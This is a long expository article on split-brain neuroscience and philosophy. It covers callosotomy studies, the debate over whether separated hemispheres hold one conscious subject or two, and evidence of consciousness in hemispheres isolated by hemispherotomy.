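Until recently, nearly all such experiments involved a few ageing patients. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested four people who had surgery as adults at a hospital in Bielefeld. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum completely in TJ, NR and LJ. They meant to do the same in BT, but stopped when an artery became congested, leaving about a centimetre at the back. This part, the splenium, carries mainly visual information in standard maps of the corpus callosum. All four patients kept the smaller bundles between the hemispheres, and tests before surgery had shown that all four relied on the left hemisphere for language.

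The researchers used bedside tests. The patient looked at the examiner's nose and said how many fingers, from one to five, the examiner was holding up on either side. The researchers also touched a spot on a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. In another test, they put an object such as a spoon or a ball into one hand for the patient to name. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for trials in which one hemisphere could do the whole task, and the second is for trials in which information had to cross between the hemispheres.

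| Test | BT (partial cut) | TJ | NR | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers seen on one side | 4/4, 4/4 | 3/3, 0/3 | 4/5, 2/5 | Not completed |
| Locating a touch | 10/10, 10/10 | 26/26, 4/30 | 7/8, 3/8 | 3/4, 0/3 |
| Naming an object by touch | 5/5, 4/5 | 6/6, 0/1 | 5/5, 3/5 | 4/5, 1/5 |

TJ's results are the clearest. She located all 26 touches when she responded with the hand that was touched, but only 4 of 30 when she had to use the other, fewer than the seven or eight she could expect from guessing. If the two tasks had been equally hard for her, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred billion times. When the researchers put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing, so they stopped after one trial. Yet she could locate touches on that hand when she answered with it, so she had not lost feeling in it.

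TJ also gave the kind of explanation that Gazzaniga had described. When she tried to copy a pattern with coloured blocks using her right hand, she could not even arrange them in a square, and she said something was wrong with her vision. She then copied most of the patterns quickly with her left hand.

Bekir and colleagues conclude that their complete cases show the classic syndrome and no sign of the unified control that Pinto reported. Stray eye movements are unlikely to explain the failures, because a glance towards the fingers would have sent their image to the speaking hemisphere and made the patient look less disconnected. However, the bedside tests did not repeat Pinto's main comparison. The patients had to say how many fingers they saw on the left but were never systematically asked to show the number with the left hand, so a failure might reflect poor vision on that side as well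 as a lack of transfer between the hemispheres. Bekir and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

### What five trials can show

The study counted a patient as disconnected on a test if he or she did better than chance within a hemisphere but not between hemispheres. A score was better than chance if the probability of scoring at least that high by guessing was below 5 per cent. With few trials, a patient who can transfer some information between hemispheres may still score too low to meet this threshold, so the rule makes it easy to find a disconnection.

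NR's object naming is an example. With his left hand he named 3 of 5 objects, and the researchers put the chance of guessing each one at 20 per cent. The probability of getting exactly *k* of five right by guessing is

C(5, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(5 − *k*),

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are right. This gives 0.0512 for three, 0.0064 for four and 0.0003 for five. The probability of three or more is their sum, 0.058, which just misses the limit, so NR's 3 of 5 counted as a failure. He would have needed four.

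If NR's true success rate at naming objects in his left hand were 60 per cent, his probability of naming at least four of five would be 0.259 + 0.078, or about 0.34. He would fail the test about two times in three, despite being three times as accurate as guessing. Even someone who could name 80 per cent would fail about one time in four.

The assumed chance rate of 20 per cent is also questionable. It would be right if NR knew which five objects to expect and guessed among them. If he did not know, he would have guessed a fork or a pair of scissors correctly much less often, and naming 3 of 5 correctly would be good evidence that he could name objects in his left hand.

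Comparing his crossed and uncrossed scores directly is more informative. In the three tests in the table combined, NR got 16 of 18 right within a hemisphere and 8 of 18 right across hemispheres. Chance would produce such a difference only about 1 per cent of the time, so he probably did have a disconnection. But he may have been able to transfer a little information, because guessing would give him about 4 of the 18 crossed answers on average, and 8 or more only about 3 per cent of the time. However, he got only 4 of 10 right when he judged whether the numbers of fingers on the two sides matched.

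NR also did well on two tests that Bekir and colleagues expected him to find difficult. He copied all the block patterns with both hands and followed nearly all spoken requests for gestures with his left hand. TJ followed only 4 of 12 such requests with her left hand, but copied all 9 gestures when she could see them. NR's family said he had practised tasks like the block puzzle, and both his hemispheres may be able to understand speech. In the complete cases, tasks are harder when information has to cross between the hemispheres, but patients differ a good deal in how much gets through and in what each hemisphere can do alone.

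### BT's remaining centimetre

BT passed every test, which surprised the researchers, who had expected him to combine what he saw on the two sides but to fail at touch and language. He located all ten touches across his hands, named 4 of 5 objects in his left hand, and in 9 of 10 trials correctly said whether the numbers of fingers on the two sides matched. He also followed every spoken request and copied every block pattern with either hand.

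BT clearly has nothing like TJ's deficit, but these tests were also too small to rule out a mild one. Someone who could locate only 75 per cent of touches across the hands would still get ten out of ten about 6 per cent of the time.

In 1977 Sperry described a precedent in animal experiments, where a strand about a centimetre wide at the back of the corpus callosum was enough to combine information across the hemispheres. He estimated that such a strand contained several hundred thousand fibres. Earlier reports on people are mixed. Some patients with only the splenium intact could combine visual information but failed other tests. Doctors had examined at least one of them within six months of surgery, whereas BT was first tested almost six years after his.

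Bekir and colleagues therefore think BT's brain reorganised itself so that other kinds of information now pass through the splenium. This is plausible, but nobody tested him soon after the operation, and he may never have had a disconnection. They also suggest that a minimum number of fibres may be needed, and that the earlier patients kept too few. Miller suspects that any reorganisation happens in the first year, and his team has begun to follow patients over time.

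BT's case also weakens the idea that pathways beneath the cortex can replace the corpus callosum in adults. All four patients had these pathways, but only BT performed normally. People born without a corpus callosum often show no disconnection syndrome, so their remaining pathways seem to be enough. Because their brains develop without the structure, other connections may take over functions that they cannot take over in an adult. The corpus callosum is therefore necessary for these tasks in most adults who grew up with one, but a human brain can also combine its two halves in other ways.

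### Brain activity in step

The same team used functional MRI to measure how closely activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together in patients from the new German group (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, 2025). After a complete cut, the normal coordination between the hemispheres broke down across many networks. Patients with a partial cut kept it, even when only a centimetre of the splenium remained. Miller says the researchers also found evidence of unusual routes from the front of BT's brain to the back, where signals may cross through the remaining fibres.

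These findings agree with the behavioural tests, but activity in the two hemispheres can rise and fall together without signals passing between them, for example when a loud noise affects both at once. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain* by scanning eight patients, six with complete cuts, at rest and while they watched films. Activity in the two hemispheres was more closely coordinated during the films, and not only in areas for sensation and movement. Shared sights and sounds can therefore make disconnected hemispheres look connected on a scan. BT's coordination is harder to explain this way, because patients with complete cuts were scanned under the same conditions and mostly lacked it.

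The film results also suggest another reason why split-brain patients seem ordinary outside the laboratory. In daily life they can move their eyes and hear their own voices, so both hemispheres receive much of the same information, which experiments are designed to prevent.

### The argument in 2026

The two sides met in March 2026 at a symposium whose abstracts appear in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). Edward de Haan, one of Pinto's co-authors, presented the 2017 results again. He concluded that cutting the connection "does not necessarily" create two conscious agents, which is slightly more cautious than the original paper's claim that it does not.

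Miller reported that some of the German patients had completed a computerised version of Pinto's task while a device tracked their eyes, and that these patients showed no sign of unified control. Eye tracking matters because a quick glance could send a picture to the other hemisphere and make control look unified when it is not. His abstract does not give how many patients did the task, their scores or their response times, and the repeat does not seem to have appeared as a full paper yet.

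Even if the result holds up, the earlier one may still be right. Pinto's patients had lived with separated hemispheres for many years, whereas TJ and LJ had the operation less than three years before their bedside tests. If patients gradually learn to cue themselves or to make better use of the remaining pathways, the German patients should answer more like DDC and DDV over time. If they do not, differences in surgery, the patients' brains or how the two teams ran the task become more likely explanations.

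## Whether a split brain holds one conscious subject or two

The dispute over Pinto's patients is about what people with separated hemispheres can do. Whether they have one conscious subject or more is a further question, which was raised before the operation existed. In 1860 the psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted that cutting the corpus callosum would turn one self into two, just as a worm cut in half becomes two living worms. William McDougall, a British psychologist who believed in something like a soul, expected consciousness to stay single. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, recounts that McDougall asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his corpus callosum if he ever became incurably ill, so that he could prove it.

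Surgeons have since performed the operation for medical reasons, but it is still unclear whether it leaves one conscious subject or two. De Haan and colleagues agree that the evidence is insufficient. One reason is that "unity of consciousness" can mean several things, and the experiments directly measure only one of them.

### Three kinds of unity

An example from Bayne's *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008) helps compare the rival views. An experimenter flashes the word "key-ring" so that "key" falls to the left of the patient's point of gaze and "ring" to the right. The right hemisphere receives "key" and the left receives "ring". The patient typically says she saw "ring", but her left hand may pick out a picture of a key and pass over pictures of a ring and of a key-ring.

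The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2025) distinguishes ten kinds of unity, three of which matter most here. Two conscious states have access unity if the same systems can use the contents of both, for example in speech or reasoning. They have phenomenal unity if there is something it is like to have them together, as when someone tastes coffee while a word is on the tip of their tongue. They have subject unity if they belong to the same subject. De Haan and colleagues mean subject unity when they ask whether consciousness is split.

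The key-ring experiment shows directly that access unity has failed, because the patient can say one word and act on the other. A failure of phenomenal unity has to be inferred. As Bayne states the argument, anyone who experienced "key" and "ring" together would have an experience of "key and ring", and the patient gives no sign of one, in words or with either hand. So if she is conscious of both words at the same moment, she does not experience them together. The conclusion that she is two subjects also requires the unity thesis, the disputed claim that all of a subject's experiences at a given time are unified.

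Divided access to information does not securely show divided experience either. Bayne describes three-year-olds who have been sorting cards by colour and are then told to sort them by animal. They usually carry on sorting by colour, yet answer correctly when asked what they should be doing. They can use what they know when they speak but not when they sort, and this is little reason to think they have two streams of consciousness.

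Bayne and David Chalmers suggested that split-brain patients might experience both words together but be unable to use the combined experience. They compared the patients to subjects in George Sperling's experiment, who glimpse an array of letters and can name only some of them. Bayne later gave up this idea. Unlike Sperling's subjects, split-brain patients don't say that they saw more than they could name. Saying "key" is also no harder than saying "ring", so a general limit on what people can report would not explain why the patient can say only one of the words.

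The argument also assumes that the right hemisphere supports experience. Some early writers denied this because the right hemisphere usually cannot speak, but that standard would also exclude babies and people who have lost language after a stroke. Bayne cites tests by Sperry's team in which patients identified pictures, and reacted to them emotionally, about as well through the right hemisphere as through the left. These results are good evidence that the right hemisphere is conscious, although signs of complex unconscious processing in other patients leave some room for doubt.

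Hemispheres can process information separately without being separate conscious subjects. Brincat and Miller, in *Cognitive independence and interactions between cerebral hemispheres*, review evidence that even intact hemispheres work partly on their own. People remember the positions of more items when the items are spread over both sides of the visual field. In monkeys attending to one side or the other, lapses of attention in the visual cortex of one hemisphere did not coincide with lapses in the other. An intact brain is normally taken to contain one subject despite this independence, so the case for two in a split brain has to rest on the loss of communication between the hemispheres after surgery.

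### Two streams of consciousness

Sperry and many later researchers concluded that each hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness after the operation. On this view, one stream contains an experience of "key" and the other an experience of "ring", and nothing in either is experienced together with anything in the other. Puccetti (1973), in *Brain Bisection and Personal Identity*, cited the patients as a reason to question the custom of assigning one mind and one person to each brain. The physician Arthur Wigan had gone further in 1844, long before the operation existed, and argued that everyone has two minds. He was impressed by people who had lost almost a whole hemisphere and still managed reasonably well.

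The two-stream view explains the key-ring result simply. Its main difficulty is that patients' deficits do not divide cleanly between the hemispheres. Bayne describes a patient, NG, who could not match a pattern felt with her right hand to one seen on the left, but could match a pattern felt with her left hand to one seen on the right, although both tasks require information from both hemispheres. NG could not name things she saw on the left, whereas another patient, LB, could name them but could not compare the two sides. If surgery had produced two completely separate streams, failures of naming and comparison should occur together more consistently.

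Emotion raises the same problem. If a siren frightens the patient while she looks at the two words, the fear spreads between the hemispheres, so it seems to accompany both "key" and "ring". Defenders of two streams can say that there are two fears with the same content, one in each stream. Bayne objects that we normally tell experiences apart by their subject, content and time, which rules out one subject having two identical fears at once. Introspection also couldn't reveal which of the two fears accompanied "key".

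This objection is weaker against someone who accepts two subjects, because each fear then belongs to a different subject. Bayne acknowledges this, but he assumes for his argument that the patient is one subject, and notes that most defenders of two streams do too. Those defenders would do better to drop that assumption.

Another objection is that patients behave like one person in daily life. This is partly because both hemispheres receive much of the same information outside the laboratory. Bayne replies that the same information could still lead the hemispheres to different decisions if their other thoughts and feelings differ. Some philosophers, including Michael Tye, therefore hold that patients have two streams of consciousness only in demanding situations such as experiments. But it is hard to see why flashing a word on a screen should divide a stream, since it does not cut any more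 fibres.

Susan Hurley argued that the unity of consciousness can depend on loops that run out through the muscles and back through the senses. An experiment that breaks these loops could then divide a mind without changing the brain's wiring. Peter Godfrey-Smith supports this by comparing species. Only placental mammals have extensive direct connections between the hemispheres, and reptiles and fish have very few, yet most animals act as single agents. Critics reply that signals passing through the senses and muscles are the wrong kind of link, and two people dancing together do seem to exchange such signals without becoming one subject. The animal comparison is also weak evidence, because split-brain patients act as single agents too, and it is unclear what that shows about experience.

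### Two subjects and one person

Schechter accepts two streams of consciousness and, unlike most earlier defenders of that view, concludes that a split-brain patient has two minds, each a subject of experience with its own perspective. She thinks the patient is still one person. On her account, one subject in the key-ring experiment sees "key" and another sees "ring", and both belong to a single human being whom other people can address and hold responsible.

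She bases the claim about persons on self-consciousness. Neither subject recognises the other as someone else, and both identify with the same body. Unlike two ordinary people sharing a room, they cannot learn to tell themselves apart. This explains why patients never report a companion, which would otherwise count against the view that there are two subjects.

One drawback of Schechter's view is that a person is no longer the same thing as a subject of experience. When the patient says "I saw a ring", "I" might refer to the subject who saw it or to the whole person, whose left hand has just picked out a key. The view also still has to explain the information that does cross between the hemispheres. Schechter replies that much of it crosses indirectly, as when one hemisphere cues the other, and that emotion depends partly on the cortex and so may be less shared than it looks. Her claim about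 emotion is hard to check because researchers disagree about where in the brain emotion arises.

### No whole number of minds

Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, considered five answers and rejected all of them. In terms of the example, they are:

- The patient has one mind, which sees "ring", and her left hand moves automatically.
- She has one mind, which sees "ring", and there is also an experience of "key" that belongs to no mind.
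- She has two minds.
- She has one strange mind that contains both experiences without combining them.
- She has one mind in ordinary life and two during the experiment.

Nagel thought the right hemisphere's performance was too intelligent and purposeful for the first two answers. He objected that two minds would not explain how well patients function as one person outside the laboratory. He also found it hard to understand how a single mind could contain both experiences, because we expect someone who has two experiences at once to be able to compare them. And he saw no reason why an experiment should create a second mind for a few minutes. He concluded that no whole number of minds fits these patients, and suspected that the ordinary idea of a single, countable mind may not strictly apply to anyone.

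Michael Lockwood's 1989 partial unity model makes this conclusion precise. In the model, the frightened patient experiences "key" together with fear and "ring" together with the same fear, but does not experience "key" together with "ring". Two experiences could then each be phenomenally unified with a third without being unified with each other, just as two people can both live next door to a third without living next door to each other.

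Partial unity fits the mixture of sharing and separation better than two entirely separate streams of consciousness do, and it allows patients to differ in how divided they are. Yet it has few supporters, because many people, Lockwood among them, have doubted that it makes sense. Bayne compares it with being a bat, which we cannot imagine, though we can easily suppose that there is something it is like to be one. He thinks we cannot even make sense of supposing that consciousness is partially unified.

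Schechter answers that nobody can imagine having two streams from a single point of view either. If being unimaginable ruled out partial unity, it would rule out two streams as well, and philosophers should not be able to settle what surgery does to the brain by reasoning alone. I find no good reply to this in the usual appeals to inconceivability, but Schechter has a different objection to partial unity. If the experiences of "key" and "ring" belong to different subjects, the shared fear would belong to both, and she thinks an experience can have only one subject.

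The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this, because two subjects whose brains overlapped might share whatever experience the common tissue supports.

iCog's *split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness* describes a related proposal that each hemisphere is conscious and so is the whole they compose. Surgery would then make the whole less unified without creating any new subjects. However, it is hard to say how the whole brain's experience of "ring" differs from the left hemisphere's.

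### One stream that switches sides

Bayne thinks the patient keeps a single, fully unified stream of consciousness, which moves between the hemispheres as her attention shifts. She is conscious of "ring" when she answers aloud and of "key" when she searches with her left hand, but never of both at once. The stream switches so quickly that she seems to be conscious of both.

His main evidence is Levy's work with pictures made from two half-faces, which she and her colleagues repeated with words, patterns and drawings of objects. Patients nearly always gave one response, and neither their words nor their expressions suggested that the other hemisphere disagreed. Levy first took the results to show two simultaneous perceptions, but later changed her mind because two perceivers should sometimes have objected to each other's answers. In an experiment by Teng and Sperry, six patients could report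 digits or count dots shown on either side alone, but missed many when they appeared on both sides at once.

Bayne has to explain why, if his model is right, patients hardly ever notice the switches. He compares them to people with neglect whom Bisiach and Luzzatti asked to imagine standing in Milan's cathedral square. These people left out the buildings on their imagined left, then named those buildings when they imagined facing the other way, and did not notice the inconsistency. This shows that brain damage can leave people unaware of a change they undergo, but Bayne accepts that he has no full explanation for split-brain patients.

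Luck's search experiment is also hard to explain on Bayne's view, because patients seemed to search both sides at the same time. Bayne could say that one of the searches was unconscious. His view and the two-stream view would then differ only over whether the hemisphere that is not in control is conscious at that moment, and the fact that it reports nothing is consistent with both views.

### One subject with unintegrated perception

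Pinto and de Haan think that one subject sees both words but cannot combine them. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture. *Conscious unity, split perception* summarises the view as one agent who perceives the whole visual field and controls the whole body. On this view, the patient should sometimes be able to name "key", and when she cannot, it is because she has trouble producing that particular response.

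Anyone who holds this view must explain what makes both experiences hers if she neither has them together nor can compare them. The obvious candidate is control of a single body. In the abstract of a paper in the University of Maryland's *Lizzie in Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* (2025), Schechter argues that this sort of unity would look quite different from the kinds philosophers usually discuss, and asks whether it would be a unity of consciousness at all. The question is fair, because two people steering one boat can also coordinate their movements.

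*A layered unity model of split-brain consciousness* (2025) tries to supply the missing phenomenal unity by proposing that experience has layers, and that surgery breaks the local ones, in which the two words would appear together, but leaves the global ones whole. It relies on the patients' preserved ability to attend to both sides. But a shared system for directing attention could also serve two subjects, much as a shared brainstem wakes both hemispheres. Both versions of the one-subject view would also lose support if the German patients' lack of unified control is confirmed.

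### What theories of consciousness predict

Integrated information theory gives the most definite prediction. In this theory, the substrate of consciousness is whatever system has the most causal power over itself as a whole, beyond that of its separate parts, as measured by Φ (phi). According to the theory, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Φ is 10 for the left hemisphere, 9 for the right and 30 for the two together, so there is one subject. As a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, Φ for the whole falls. There is still one subject at 10.1, but at 9.9 the left hemisphere has a higher Φ than the whole and becomes a subject on its own, which leaves the right hemisphere as another. Cutting a few fibres would therefore turn one mind into two, and "key" and "ring" would then belong to different subjects.

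In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a central workspace, mainly in the frontal lobes, broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. De Haan and colleagues note that the theory is not very explicit about split brains, but seems to imply two subjects because each hemisphere has its own frontal hub. Recurrent processing theory, which links consciousness to signals passing back and forth within sensory areas, is compatible with there being only one. Its defenders think that even healthy people are conscious of things they have not attended to or combined. For instance, when people track moving objects on both sides, each hemisphere tracks one side, yet people seem to see the whole display. However, their hemispheres are still connected, so this does not show that a single subject could remain after the connection is cut.

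In his 2026 abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium, Christof Koch argues that findings from the German patients support integrated information theory. He says that complete cuts produce two minds, as the theory predicts, whereas BT kept a single mind with about a centimetre of the splenium intact. He adds that this fits the theory's conjecture that everyday experience depends on the back of the cortex, which those fibres connect.

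BT's results are compatible with integrated information theory but do little to favour it over its rivals. He passed tests of whether information crosses between the hemispheres, and any theory that ties unity to communication predicts that someone who passes them has one mind. Nobody has calculated Φ for his brain, so we don't know whether it is higher for the whole than for each half. The theory's distinctive claim is that the change from one mind to two is sudden, and comparing a brain that has a centimetre of connecting fibres with one that has none cannot show that. Behaviour can change by degrees. NR, for example, had a complete cut but may still have transferred a little information.

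The claim about the back of the cortex is weaker still. Supporting it would require a comparison with someone who kept an equally thin strand at the front. Signals from the front of BT's brain may also cross through his splenium, so his case does not distinguish the roles of the two regions.

### Tests that might decide

De Haan and colleagues propose asking each hemisphere to make a free choice. The patient would pick one of four options and show the choice by imagining something specific, as Owen's patients did, while a scanner read the imagery from both hemispheres at once. The test uses imagery because either hemisphere can move parts of both arms. If one subject makes the decision, the two readings should match. If two subjects choose independently and at random, the readings should match on about a quarter of trials.

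People rarely choose at random, though. If both hemispheres picked the same favourite 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three options 10 per cent of the time, they would match on 52 per cent of trials (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) without communicating. Researchers could estimate how often shared habits alone would produce a match by comparing the left hemisphere's choice on one trial with the right hemisphere's on another.

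Even a clean result would not settle the question. Two subjects might make matching choices because cues or pathways beneath the cortex link them. Differing choices would be strong evidence against one subject in control, but a defender of that view could say that one of the choices was unconscious. The right hemisphere would also have to understand the instructions, which it may not do in every patient.

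Other proposals use the brain's electrical responses. When someone detects a target, EEG shows a wave called the P300, which may reflect conscious processing. In 1990 Marta Kutas and colleagues found that this wave was smaller in split-brain patients when targets appeared on both sides at once. De Haan and colleagues think this suggests some integration of conscious processing, but two conscious subjects competing for one limited resource might produce the same effect.

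Another test could check whether the right hemisphere is conscious at all. A listener repeatedly hears three high tones followed by a low one, and then hears four high tones. The last tone is unusual only compared with the longer pattern, and the brain seems to produce an electrical response called the P300 to it only when consciousness is unimpaired. A P300 from the right hemisphere would strengthen the case that it has experiences, but wouldn't show whether they belong to a subject of its own. All the proposed tests have this limit, because they measure information, choice or electrical activity, and each side of the debate can fit those results to its own account of who has the experience. The tests could still make one account much harder to defend than the others, but few patients remain to take them.

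### Twins with joined brains

Conjoined twins whose brains are connected present the reverse of the split-brain case. The best-known are Krista and Tatiana Hogan, who were born in Canada in 2006 joined at the head. Scans show a bridge of tissue that appears to connect one twin's thalamus to the other's. The girls have separate cortices and different tastes and temperaments, and everyone who knows them treats them as two people.

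Their family has told journalists that one twin can taste what the other eats and see what the other is looking at. These are anecdotes, and they may have ordinary explanations, since the twins are always together, feel each other move, and know each other's habits. A proper test would blindfold one twin, show the other a randomly chosen picture, prevent whispering or signalling, and repeat this many times. No scientific journal seems to have published detailed results from such a test.

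If the reports are accurate, sensory information crosses between two subjects without making them one, which would count against treating any exchange beneath the cortex as proof that a split-brain patient is a single subject. The crossing would not show that the twins share an experience, since a signal from one thalamus could produce a separate taste in each girl. Lockwood's model and the duplication of experiences therefore both remain possible here too, and the twins could not easily tell which is true by describing their experiences to each other.

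### Where the subject would be

If Sperry or Schechter is right, each of the two conscious subjects resides mainly in one hemisphere, and the brainstem only enables both. This agrees with the evidence that people stay conscious after losing either hemisphere. It fits less well with the theory that the brainstem generates experience, because the surgery does not divide the brainstem.

Bayne's model gives the deeper structures a larger role. He suggests that cortical activity contributes to consciousness only when it is integrated with systems centred on the thalamus. A single stream of consciousness could then continue as its contents move from one hemisphere to the other. If Pinto and de Haan are right, either such deep connections are enough to make one subject, or a subject's experiences do not need to be integrated anywhere. In the second case, it would be a mistake to search for a place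 where they are integrated.

On Lockwood's model, the experiences of "key" and "ring" depend on different hemispheres and the fear depends on tissue the hemispheres share, so no boundary in the brain encloses exactly one subject. Nagel's conclusion goes further, because it leaves no definite number of subjects to locate. Researchers might then find the neural activity underlying each experience and still be unable to say where the subject is.

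## Hemispheres cut off from the body and the rest of the brain

After a callosotomy, both hemispheres still receive signals from the senses, control muscles and connect with the brainstem, so researchers can test what each one does. After a hemispherotomy, one hemisphere can do none of these things. The surgeon cuts the fibres that join a diseased hemisphere, or a large part of one, to the brainstem, the thalamus and the opposite hemisphere, but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. Surgeons use the operation for severe epilepsy, mostly in children, and now prefer it to removing the hemisphere because it causes fewer complications.

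The patient goes on living with the other hemisphere. Surgeons isolated the right hemisphere of one boy, MA, when he was 14, and he later attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. He is clearly conscious, but his words and actions depend on his left hemisphere, so neither he nor anyone else would notice if his right hemisphere had experiences of its own.

### Islands of awareness

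In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini asked whether there could be an "island of awareness", a stream of consciousness that sensory signals do not shape and movement cannot express. Patients with cognitive motor dissociation do not fit this definition, because they hear instructions and follow them. A hemispherotomy usually isolates the hemisphere more completely, although fibres for smell sometimes survive and a few connections may remain through the hypothalamus and the crossing of the optic nerves.

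People can stay conscious for a time with very little contact with the world, as dreams and ketamine anaesthesia show. Bayne and colleagues add severe cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain. A few patients become so paralysed and numb that their condition resembles brain death, yet some later remember vivid experiences from that time. But in all these people, the cortex is still connected to the thalamus and brainstem. An isolated hemisphere has lost those connections, so it is the nearest thing to a test of whether the cortex alone is enough for consciousness.

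Bayne and colleagues compare consciousness to a forest fire started by lightning, which a cigarette could have started instead. Similarly, if the deep structures merely activate the cortex, electrical or chemical stimulation might in principle replace them, and the cortex could be the whole substrate of consciousness. But if activity in the deep structures is itself part of the substrate, no stimulation of an isolated hemisphere would make it conscious. Some deep structures might play the first role and others the second.

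Convincing evidence of consciousness in an isolated hemisphere would show that the cortex can be enough for consciousness, and would refute the theory that all experience originates in the brainstem. Evidence of unconsciousness would settle much less, because the brainstem theory and the view that the brainstem only powers the cortex both predict it.

Theodor Rüber, who studies these patients in Bonn, says in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that he imagines any such experience would feel like dreaming. Bayne and colleagues leave open whether the island would be a second subject or a second stream of consciousness belonging to the patient. The second view is harder to defend in these patients than after a callosotomy, because the two sides no longer share a brainstem, a body or cues.

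### Networks that outlast the operation

For *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020), Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues scanned MA and a younger boy, JJ, with functional MRI about three years after their operations. Activity in the two hemispheres hardly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.09 in MA and 0.03 in JJ, compared with medians of 0.50 and 0.75 in healthy people of their ages. Blood flow in the isolated hemisphere was little more than a third of normal in MA and about three quarters of normal in JJ. The researchers still found the usual networks inside each isolated hemisphere, including those for vision, hearing and movement.

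Blood vessels can create false connections on such scans. JJ's scan seemed to show a link between his isolated hemisphere and his cerebellum, which the surgery should have made impossible. The link disappeared when the researchers removed the signal from a large vein. The networks remained after the same correction, so this vein, at least, does not explain them.

The team also used a computer program to estimate MA's level of consciousness. They had trained it on scans of 26 minimally conscious and 19 vegetative patients, so it could only compare a scan with those two groups. It estimated a 0.65 probability that MA's isolated hemisphere belonged with the minimally conscious patients, and a 0.96 probability that his connected hemisphere did. They did not use the program on JJ, who was less like the patients in its training data.

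Descriptions of this result differ, even within the paper. A figure caption places the isolated hemisphere closer to the vegetative group and describes its chance of counting as minimally conscious as low, but the chance was 0.65, which is not low. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, a 2025 study of other patients, says that the program matched the hemisphere to the minimally conscious group. The numbers fit that summary better, but they are poor evidence either way. The program had no category for normal consciousness, so it put even the hemisphere MA uses to speak three languages in the minimally conscious group, with near certainty. Blauwblomme and colleagues call the result indicative and warn that the program was trained on data from adults with severe brain damage.

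Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied a larger group in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*. They chose the default mode network because it becomes more active when people daydream, remember or plan, which an isolated hemisphere might conceivably still do. They compared 26 patients with 24 healthy people, but could analyse the isolated hemisphere in only eight patients because damage in the other 18 covered too much of the area the network normally occupies.

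The researchers picked a point in the precuneus, towards the back of the hemisphere's inner face, and measured how closely activity elsewhere followed activity there. In the isolated hemispheres, activity in the network's frontal part still rose and fell with activity at that point, and these positive correlations did not differ significantly from those in healthy people. Some areas outside the network normally become less active when the network becomes more active. These negative correlations were significantly weaker than normal in the isolated hemispheres, but not in the connected ones.

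Two patients also had scans from before surgery. In both, the original network was still recognisable afterwards as two separate halves. In one patient, however, the isolated half no longer showed a link to its frontal part five months after the operation.

With only eight patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate weakening of the network. The analysis also blurs the images slightly, and the main parts of the network lie near the midline, so some signal from the connected hemisphere may have leaked into the disconnected one. But a large leak should have produced correlations between the hemispheres, and the team found no significant ones.

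### Slow waves in children who are awake

Michele Colombo and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, used EEG instead. They searched the records of a Milan epilepsy centre and found ten children with suitable recordings from before and after surgery. Surgeons had isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of them, and the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes of one hemisphere in the other three. The children were awake during both recordings, and the second took place 7 to 35 months after the operation. The researchers analysed only stretches without epileptic discharges.

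In deep sleep, large groups of cortical neurons fall silent together and then start firing again about once a second, which appears on an EEG as slow waves. These pauses may matter for experience because they interrupt the complex exchanges between cortical areas that many researchers think consciousness requires. After surgery, the power of waves below two cycles a second rose on the isolated side in all ten children. It also rose on the connected side in nine of them, but the average change there was not statistically significant.

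The team's other measure, the spectral exponent, takes faster waves into account as well. An EEG contains waves of many frequencies, and the faster ones are generally weaker. Their power *P* falls with frequency *f* roughly as

*P*(*f*) ∝ *f*^β,

where β is the spectral exponent, a negative number. If β is −1, waves at 10 cycles a second have a tenth of the power of waves at 1 cycle a second. If β is −2, they have only a hundredth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow waves dominate more. Losing cortex may weaken the whole signal, but if it weakens every frequency in the same proportion, the exponent stays the same.

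Colombo, Napolitani and colleagues (2019), in *The spectral exponent of the resting EEG indexes the presence of consciousness*, tested the measure on people under three anaesthetics. The exponent became much more negative under propofol and xenon but stayed close to its waking value under ketamine. According to *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, a 2026 review, all six people given ketamine reported dreams afterwards. None of the six given propofol or the six given xenon did, although one person in the xenon group mentioned a vague impression. The exponent therefore seems to track experience and not just whether someone responds. *Aperiodic component of the electroencephalogram power spectrum* reports that the exponent separated waking from anaesthesia almost perfectly in a larger group of surgical patients.

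To interpret the children's exponents, Colombo and colleagues compared them with recordings of 44 healthy children, first awake and then asleep. Non-REM sleep, in which slow waves occur, has three stages, from N1, the lightest, to N3, the deepest. The table shows which state the average exponent on each side most resembled.

| Side of the brain | Before surgery | After surgery |
|---|---|---|
| The side surgeons isolated | N1 sleep | Between N2 and N3 sleep |
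| The connected side | Waking | Waking |

After surgery, nine of the ten isolated hemispheres had an exponent outside the range of the waking children, and the exponent in the tenth was lower than in all but one of those children. The comparison with anaesthesia is looser because the team did not record any children under anaesthesia. They relied instead on earlier studies, which had found similar values under deep anaesthesia and in the vegetative state.

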